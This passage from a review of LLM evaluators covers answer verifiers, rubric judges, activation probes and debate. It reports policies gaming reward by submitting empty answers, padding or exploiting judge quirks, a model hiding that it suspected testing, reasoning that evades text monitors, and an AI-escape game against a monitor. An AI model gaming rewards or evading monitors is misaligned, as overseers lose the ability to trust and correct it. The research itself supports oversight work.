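Sutawika and colleagues also checked whether the policy had only learned to score well with the judge that saw the reference. They had the same model compare the finished policies without the reference, and it preferred the policy trained on verdicts made with the reference to the one trained on verdicts made without it. This is reassuring, but the model may have the same preferences whether or not it sees the reference.

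### Small verifiers that compare final answers

Many training runs need an evaluator only to decide whether a final answer matches the reference. Simple programs can fail even at this. One that compares text would reject "187.5 thousand dollars" as an answer to the software licence question, where the reference is $187,500. More elaborate programs recognize equivalent formulas but still miss many matches. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that Math-Verify, a widely used program of this kind, was right on 67% of a public set of such comparisons, while GPT-4o was right on 94%.

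In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to do only this task. To build a test set, they collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models. They discarded the cases on which three general Qwen2.5 models agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled the remaining cases.

| Verifier | Parameters | Accuracy on the hard cases |
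|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, general model | 72 billion | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o, general model | Not published | 76.4% |
| Tencent's verifier | 7 billion | 78.5% |
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1, general model | Not published | 81.1% |
| CompassVerifier | 3 billion | 85.0% |
| CompassVerifier | 32 billion | 90.8% |

The smallest xVerify model learned the task by imitating GPT-4o and then outscored it. So a model needs very few parameters to compare answers if it has been trained to do so. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general Qwen2.5 models, because the test set keeps the cases on which three of them disagreed, and because CompassVerifier trained on data from the same collection. But CompassVerifier's 3-billion-parameter version still beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hard part of another team's benchmark, by 87.4% to 78.5%.

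The researchers then used several verifiers to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. On problems from a 2024 American competition, rewards from Math-Verify, a program, raised the policy's score by about 6 points, while rewards from CompassVerifier, a language model, raised it by 18.5. Other language-model verifiers produced gains of roughly 15 to 17 points. Using a language model instead of a program therefore mattered much more than which language model was used, probably because Math-Verify rejected correct answers, which slows learning.

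### Judges that pass an empty answer

A judge can pass a response that contains no answer, even with the reference in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. In that run, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged a 7-billion-parameter policy's responses by comparing them with reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer attempted the questions, but the judge passed about 90% of them. This is the collapse described earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

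The policy went this way because doing so earns more reward. If the judge grades real attempts correctly, a policy that can solve half the questions earns an average of 0.5 by trying and 0.9 by writing nothing of substance.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses without any content, using questions from five benchmarks. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers. The highest rate in the table is for one empty response on one benchmark.

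| Judge | Agreement with people (κ) | Empty responses passed, average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.81 | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.88 | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.80 | 13% | 31% |
| Tencent's verifier, 7 billion | 0.91 | 1% | 12% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.1% | 3% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people more than the 7-billion-parameter one did, but it passed five times as many empty responses. Tests on ordinary answers couldn't reveal this weakness because almost none of those answers were empty. Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined agreement with people and resistance to empty responses. The smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, seldom passed an empty response, but its agreement with people on ordinary answers was barely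 above chance (κ of 0.10).

The researchers suspect that a large judge solves the question itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and passes the response without properly comparing it with the reference. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt. The large Qwen judge's average pass rate for empty responses fell from 88% to zero on primary-school mathematics and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions. The judge did better in this test when it saw less than the policy. However, judges often need the question to assess open-ended answers, even though they don't need it to compare two numbers.

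Having the judges reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably lower the pass rate for empty responses. The large Qwen judge's average rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 13% to 40%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train Tencent's verifier. The resulting judges, called Master-RM, passed almost no empty responses, including kinds absent from their training data, and still agreed with people on ordinary answers. They were tested on a fixed set of responses, though, so a policy in training could still find another flaw.

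### Rubrics under a weak and a strong verifier

Questions about medical symptoms or scientific explanations often have no single final answer to compare, but a judge can check the response against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses rubrics in which every criterion has a positive weight, so that

reward = weight of the criteria credited ÷ weight of all criteria

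If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the verifier credits the first two, the reward is 0.8. The policy never receives the criteria during training.

The main policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini was the weak verifier and gpt-oss-120b the strong one. The gold evaluator was a panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three panel members rejected.

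| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of what the weak verifier newly rewarded was not in the answers, according to the panel. Part of the starting share may be noise, because a verdict that flips between two measurements also counts as newly rewarded, so the rise in the share is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these larger policies higher scores.

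The weak verifier still improved the policy for about 200 steps, as measured by HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score rose to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, which was still higher than before training. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

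GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in *Gained In Translation*, where it helped the policy, but an answer key supplied a separate reward for correct results in that experiment. Here, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were the entire reward, so no other signal corrected the policy when it learned to trigger false credits.

The panel is a less certain standard than its members' reputations suggest. The researchers compared all the models' judgments with those of medical and scientific experts on a different set of answers, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and on fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak one 75 to 76, so the strong verifier applied rubrics about as well as the panel. When the two disagreed, the panel may sometimes have been wrong, and mistakes shared by the panel and the verifier would not appear in the figures.

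Calling three large models at every measurement is also expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign they could measure from the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubrics without seeing them. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The two turning points were within 100 steps of each other in all four runs, while the weak verifier's reward gave no sign that training should stop.

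The same measurement shows how much seeing the rubric helps. The untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubrics, while the policy trained under the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without them. The policy could already write most of what the rubrics required, so a large part of its task in training was to learn what a rubric was likely to contain.

### Criteria applied wrongly

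An evaluator with a reference answer or rubric can fail by misapplying it, as the judges that passed empty responses did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorts 53,447 false credits into three groups of similar size.

- In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the verifier settled for some of them. One medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. An error of this kind would be to credit an answer that gives only the first half.
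- In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better verifier seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. All three kinds are optimistic errors, the type that did more damage in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments.

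A judge can also reward features that its rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created such preferences to track their effect. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored a 4-billion-parameter policy's answers against a rubric. The same judge then added 0.5 to the reward if an answer had one chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

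In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature. The damage extended beyond the training questions. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise, even though the larger judge had a rubric.

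How soon the policy began exploiting the feature depended on how common the feature was in good answers relative to bad ones. In two runs, it was about as common in both early in training, and exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. In two others, the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those for a bad one, and exploitation began at steps 460 and 478. When a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers makes it more common even before the policy has learned that the feature itself is rewarded. With six runs this is only a pattern, but it suggests that the most urgent judge flaws to look for are those that reward common habits of good answers.

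### What the rubric leaves out

This kind of access can also fail when the reference or rubric omits something important, which a better verifier can't correct. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the three panel models compared answers from the untrained policy with answers from the policy trained under the strong verifier. They preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% without them.

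The models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers trace this to the rubrics, where about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on the answer being free of errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%.

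The policy in the access-control task had padded its explanations similarly when its evaluator ignored extra features. The medical experiment shows only a correlation between the rubrics and the longer answers, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each configuration only once.

The preference for the untrained policy may be weaker than it looks. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the models to count false claims, to rate conciseness among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with these instructions were bound to be hard on long answers. No patients or doctors compared the two policies. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

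A stronger verifier reduced the harm but did not remove it. GPT-5.4, judging without rubrics, gave medical answers an overall rating 2.26 points lower after training with the weak verifier and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. For science answers, the rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

Developers could give more weight to errors, add criteria for undesirable content, or update the rubrics as the policy changes, but the experiment tested none of these. Listing what a good answer contains is also easier than listing everything that could be wrong with a bad one. A rubric for the software licence question might award points for recording the licence revenue immediately and for reaching $187,500. A policy could earn those points by giving both accounting methods and both totals, unless the rubric included a criterion against also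 giving $30,000.

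## Experiments with access to the policy's internal activations

Unlike a rubric or a reference answer, the policy's activations can reveal information about the policy that doesn't appear in its output. For example, when a policy makes up a date of birth, its activations may indicate that it is guessing. An evaluator that could read this information might detect the fabrication without knowing the right date.

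### How a probe reads activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. A single number rarely means anything, but certain combinations correlate with particular concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "this claim is doubtful".

The simplest kind of probe uses one such combination. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a network of three neurons. Suppose the activations average (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) over a set of true claims and (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) over a set of false ones. The difference is (0.6, 0, 0.3), so the probe multiplies the first activation by 0.6 and the third by 0.3 and adds the results. True claims score 0.15 on average and false ones 0.60. A new claim with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.51, which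 is above the midpoint of 0.375, so the probe flags it as false. More elaborate probes adjust their weights until the scores fit the labelled examples, and can combine activations from several tokens and layers.

So little arithmetic can be enough because the policy has already parsed the claim and related it to whatever it learned about the subject. The probe only reads out the result. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the activations hold the information in a form that even a very simple observer can use.

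But a probe needs examples labeled as true or false. The labels can come from experts' reference answers, human raters, or a stronger model with a search engine. A probe is therefore partly a cheaper substitute for an expensive evaluator. The evaluator labels a sample, and the probe imitates it on the millions of outputs that training produces.

### A policy trained on probe scores

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims stated as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Their policy was the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model.

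The policy first wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, split the answers into nearly 5 million separate claims and checked each one twice with a web search. It found support for 65% of the claims, found none for 23%, and left the rest undecided. An average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

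The researchers then told the policy which claims were unsupported and asked it to maintain, correct or retract each one. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the policy's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one. Its retractions withdrew the right claim 69% of the time.

These labels trained four probes.

| Probe | What it estimates | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
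| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before | Gemini's division of the answers into claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Gemini's verdicts after searching the web |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | About 489,000 graded corrections |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | About 138,000 graded retractions |

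These probes are larger than the one in the three-neuron example. Judging by its published dimensions, the classification probe has roughly 16 million parameters, still only about 0.1% as many as the policy.

During training, the policy wrote an answer, and the first two probes picked out claims that were at least 70% likely to be unsupported. The policy had to deal with each of these in a separate exchange, several times over, and each attempt earned

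reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The correction probe scored corrections, and the retraction probe scored retractions. An unchanged copy of the policy judged legibility and relevance by reading the text. Since retracting is easier than correcting, the policy might have learned to earn reward by retracting everything, so the researchers added an adjustable weight that pushed it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

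After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as graded by Gemini. Most of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the answers. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original answers, the trained policy avoided 10 without any help. Another 35 disappeared because corrections inserted while the policy was writing made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved a net 13, and for these the system used the probes to pick the best of 32 attempts. Even without training, the original model had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it was run with the same probes and the same kind of insertions. Training therefore contributed the 10%, plus whatever the policy gained in skill at correcting itself.

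The policy doesn't seem to have gained its reward by cheating. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it had not become vague. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9% of them. Scores on ten standard tests changed little, though the score on one test of general knowledge fell by 2 points. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, using the same prompts and tools. If it wrongly rejects some kind of true claim, a policy that learned to avoid such claims would appear to hallucinate less. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't replace an independent gold evaluator.

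### What the probes saved

Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The $3,818 excludes the cost of training the probes, for which Gemini checked 5 million claims twice in batches of ten (about a million calls with web search) and graded some 660,000 corrections and retractions. A developer who trains one policy once might therefore save little or nothing. The savings grow if the same probes are used for longer runs, or also to monitor the finished model, as they were here.

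In a separate test, the original model made up to 256 attempts at handling each hallucination, and either the probes or the model itself chose the best. When Gemma graded its own attempts from 1 to 10, more attempts helped only slightly. With 256 attempts, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma ranks the attempts well in its activations but can't express the ranking when asked. They may be right, but the probes were also trained on more than half a million graded examples, and Gemma wasn't. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Gemma trained as a judge on the same grades.

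Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used far cheaper labels. Their system answers questions from supplied passages, and its reward combined two things:

reward = α × overlap with the reference answer − λ × estimated risk of hallucination

A small network computed the risk score from the strength of selected signals inside the model. It was trained on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions with true and false answers, and the researchers never retrained it for the new tasks. On one set of questions, with three base models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 10.7, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points lower than for the best competing system. Because that system was another team's, the risk score may not explain the whole difference.

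It is also a little puzzling that this worked. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly answers that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, then adds that it has 18,000 iron parts and 2.5 million rivets. Those numbers are roughly right, but the passage doesn't mention them. A probe that perfectly separated true claims from false ones would not flag them, although the system was supposed to learn to stay within the passage. Perhaps the network had learned to detect something broader than falsehood, such as the model's reliance on memory.

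### Reading an unchanged copy of the policy

During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original policy, which read the text that the current policy had written. This matters because training can raise a probe's score either by changing the text the policy writes or by changing the activations that the same text produces. Suppose the policy writes a false date and the probe scores it 0.2. If the probe read the current policy's activations, training could in principle change them until the same false date scored 0.9. A frozen copy always produces the same activations for the same text, so the score stays at 0.2 until the text changes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen copy for the same reason when training a model that writes practice tasks for other models.

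In an experiment on harmful responses, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*) found that probes on a frozen copy of the model led to less harmful policies than probes they kept updating during training, at the same level of usefulness.

A frozen copy does not block the first route when the new text is bad. If claims that begin "According to official records" tend to produce activations like those of true claims, the policy can earn a high score by adding the phrase to an invented claim. In this respect, the probe and the frozen copy together are an ordinary reward model with a fixed set of weaknesses. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* treats this as a real risk and tries several probes at once to stop the policy from exploiting the quirks of one or writing tasks on only a few topics. Prasad and colleagues relied on the legibility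 and relevance scores to keep the text natural. They found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the probes in 360 steps, but think longer training might change this.

The copy also has no access to anything the policy has learned since the copy was made. If training taught the policy a new fact, the copy would still rate it as doubtful. And if the policy had reasons for writing a sentence that weren't stated in it, the copy would not have them, because it only reads the sentence. This gives the evaluator much less access to the agent's thinking than Christiano hoped for in informed oversight. Prasad and colleagues point out that the copy could even be a different model from the policy.

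### What a policy bases its answers on

Some properties of a policy show up only in the policy itself. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a model expresses from what it relies on. Their example is a model that scores job applications. A judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but can't tell from the résumé and the score whether the gender affected the score. An outsider could sometimes find out by changing the gender and running the model again. With access to the activations, a developer can measure the influence directly and train against it:

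training loss = error on the task + λ × average of (influence of the concept on the answer)²

The first test used photographs of birds in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. Because the bird and the background both give the right answer every time, a model can't learn which to use from the labels, or from an evaluator that only checks answers. With the penalty on the background's influence, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was as high as the test allowed. In another test, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, without any change to the preference data that had caused it.

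This supports the value of access to the policy's activations more strongly than the hallucination experiments do, because an evaluator could in principle check a date without that access. But someone still had to decide which concept should have no influence and supply examples of it.

### Reading the judge instead of the policy

A probe can also read a judge's activations while the judge compares two answers. This requires internal access only to the judge, so a developer could do it for a policy they can only query. The probe makes better use of what the judge has already computed, but it adds no information about the policy or the question.

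*Opening LLM Judges* tested 64 open-weight evaluators with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. In the hardest set of comparisons, the answer that looks better is always the worse one. On this set, fifty evaluators chose the better answer only 45.6% of the time on average, even after the researchers averaged their verdicts over both orders of the answers. A probe on the same evaluators' activations chose correctly 84.6% of the time.

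Much of that improvement may come from length. In this set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe can learn this rule from the labels. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. With randomly shuffled labels, it was 50.7%. The judges' activations therefore contained a real preference for the better answer that was missing from their verdicts, but it was weaker than one would infer from the first figure.

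Results from six of the eight sets of comparisons show how much depends on this.

| Test set | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probe on the judges' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

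The probe adds nothing where length doesn't predict quality. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a probe is worth training if length alone predicts the labels at least 75% of the time. The probe also added nothing on two rubric tasks, in which judges scored one answer at a time. It agreed with human scores about as well as the judges did on one task and slightly less well on the other, though each task had only 80 human scores. It is therefore unlikely to be much help to developers who train policies on rubrics.

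Retraining the judge is the obvious alternative to using a probe. On a mixed test, a 41-parameter probe trained on 3,349 human labels reached 75.3% accuracy. The unchanged 24-billion-parameter judge reached 70.0%, and retraining all its parameters on the same labels, using a standard recipe without tuning, lowered its accuracy to 65.9%. In another comparison, a lighter form of retraining beat the probe by 72.4% to 63.4%, so the probe's main advantages are that it takes little compute and leaves the judge unchanged.

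The probe's choices also served as labels for training small policies to prefer one answer over another. On the adversarial comparisons, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the judge's verdicts ranked 46.3% of new pairs correctly. Training on the probe's choices raised this to 78.7%, close to the 82.5% reached with human labels. But always preferring the shorter answer would score almost exactly the same as the probe-trained policy, so that policy may have learned little else. On RewardBench 2, training on the probe's choices gained only 1 to 3 points over training on the verdicts. In both experiments the answers were fixed in advance, so the policies could not write answers that exploited the probe.

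### What the policy does not represent

A probe can detect only what the network represents, so it can show that the policy doubts a claim but not that a confident belief is false. In the software licence example, a policy that has learned to spread all revenue evenly may show no sign of doubt when it writes $30,000. A probe may also flag a correct answer if the policy guessed a date correctly.

Labels from a web search reduce this limit a little. The classification probe may have learned that Gemma tends to get the birth years of minor officials wrong, and flag such a claim even when Gemma is not particularly uncertain about it. Because the probe would be judging the type of claim, it would flag true claims of that type as readily as false ones.

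In tests with the trained policy, the probes caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. If an answer contains 15 hallucinations and the probes catch 56% of them, they flag about 8 for correction and miss 7. A lower threshold or a better probe would catch some of those 7. But training never penalizes the ones in which the policy is highly confident, so they make up a growing share of its mistakes as it learns to avoid claims it is less confident in.

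This limit matters less for judging a policy's conduct than for checking facts. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. A policy that looks up the expected test results instead of solving the problem probably has to represent what it is doing. But a policy that drifted into citing irrelevant accounting standards because a judge rewarded them might not represent this as cheating.

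Training against a probe can also make the probe less reliable, because the policy's way of representing the concept may change.

### Turning activations into text

Each of these probes tests for one thing that somebody chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool, developed at the AI company Anthropic. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labels. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

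An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the description can't be checked directly. The researchers instead compared their findings with those of other methods. Fel and colleagues warn that when one model describes another's activations, the description may reflect what the describing model knows.

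Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning this way, a monitor that reads only their text may miss more, so Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations.

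## Contests between weaker overseers and stronger agents

An evaluator that can see the policy's activations has an advantage over it, but in other settings the policy has the advantage because it is more skilled, knows something the evaluator doesn't, or both. Researchers measure how much this matters by setting models of unequal ability against each other and counting how often the weaker one succeeds. As in the older theory, the agent is the policy and the overseer is the evaluator. Most of these experiments train neither side.

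### Four games and one gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 14 language models as both overseer and agent in four games. In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) try to identify one player with a secret role. In Debate, two agents argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges. In Backdoor Code, the agent hides a fault in a program, and the overseer has to say whether there is one. In Wargames, the agent plays an AI trying to escape from its developer, the overseer plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

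Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, which they used as a measure of general ability.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Agent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
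| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the agent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column estimates the best that a chain of overseers could do, rather than the outcome of a single match. In the chain, each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the estimate multiplies the steps' probabilities of success.

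Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead in a game against an agent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Against an agent 400 points more able, the overseer has no lead and wins half the time. If the overseer instead supervises an intermediate model that supervises the agent, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 56% because more steps can fail.

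The 51.7% success rate for debate is barely above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. It is much higher than the rates for the other games because random play almost never wins those. The estimates also extend the fitted lines beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena.

The slopes are more informative than the percentages. Suppose an overseer and an agent start level, and the agent then gains 400 points of general ability. If that gain adds 600 points to the agent's rating in one game and nothing in another, the overseer would win 3% of the time in the first game and still 50% in the second. A 400-point gap in general ability therefore means little without knowing the task and how much general ability helps each side.

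In Wargames, for example, more able agents hardly did better, so the low estimate probably reflects how hard the game is for the overseer more than the gap in ability between overseer and agent. In Backdoor Code, more able agents won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Among programs that worked, overseers were no more likely to miss the fault in those written by more able agents.

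The games also differ in what the two sides know. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, the agent knows the secret that the overseer has to discover. In the main debate test, which used general-knowledge questions, both sides saw the same question. Differences in results between the games therefore can't be attributed to skill alone.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate was originally a proposal for training. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested that two agents take turns making short statements, and that a person then judge which of them gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI, where the three worked, said it hoped that a dispute too large for the judge would narrow to a claim simple enough to check. In the software licence example, the two sides might end up disagreeing only about whether the customer could use the software from the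 first day, which a judge could look up in the contract.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and their quotations from it. A program checked the quotations against the text.

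| How the judge answered | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas a more persuasive lone advocate made them less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained debaters on the same kind of question, again with a judge that couldn't see the story. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy only in debate.

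In the main test by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge and the debaters were the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, so the debaters had more information than the judge but no more skill. The researchers acknowledge that future models may also be better at reasoning than their overseers. They also doubt that the result would hold without checked quotations, since a debater could then invent a story in which its answer was right.

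### Debates with equal information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

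When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All four judges did best when they could read the article themselves. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. On the five text-only tasks with shared information, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. The researchers suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

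In training, the agent would choose its own answer instead of defending an assigned one. When the agent chose a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if they also heard an opponent. With an opponent, they also rejected more right answers. This may be a good trade for training, because accepting wrong answers makes an evaluator optimistic.

Newer models have produced larger gains with equal information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve a problem and a second copy, the critic, assess whether the solution was right. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions, compared with the solver's defense alone. The first three rows are for programming problems and the last two for logic puzzles.

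| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the solver can solve | Problems the judge can solve | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 74% | 65% | 7 or 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 68% | 59% | 1 point, within chance |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | 65% | 52% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14 points |
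| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 16 points |

The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain which pairings benefited. It was 9 points in each of the first two, but only one of them gained. The third had a wider gap and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

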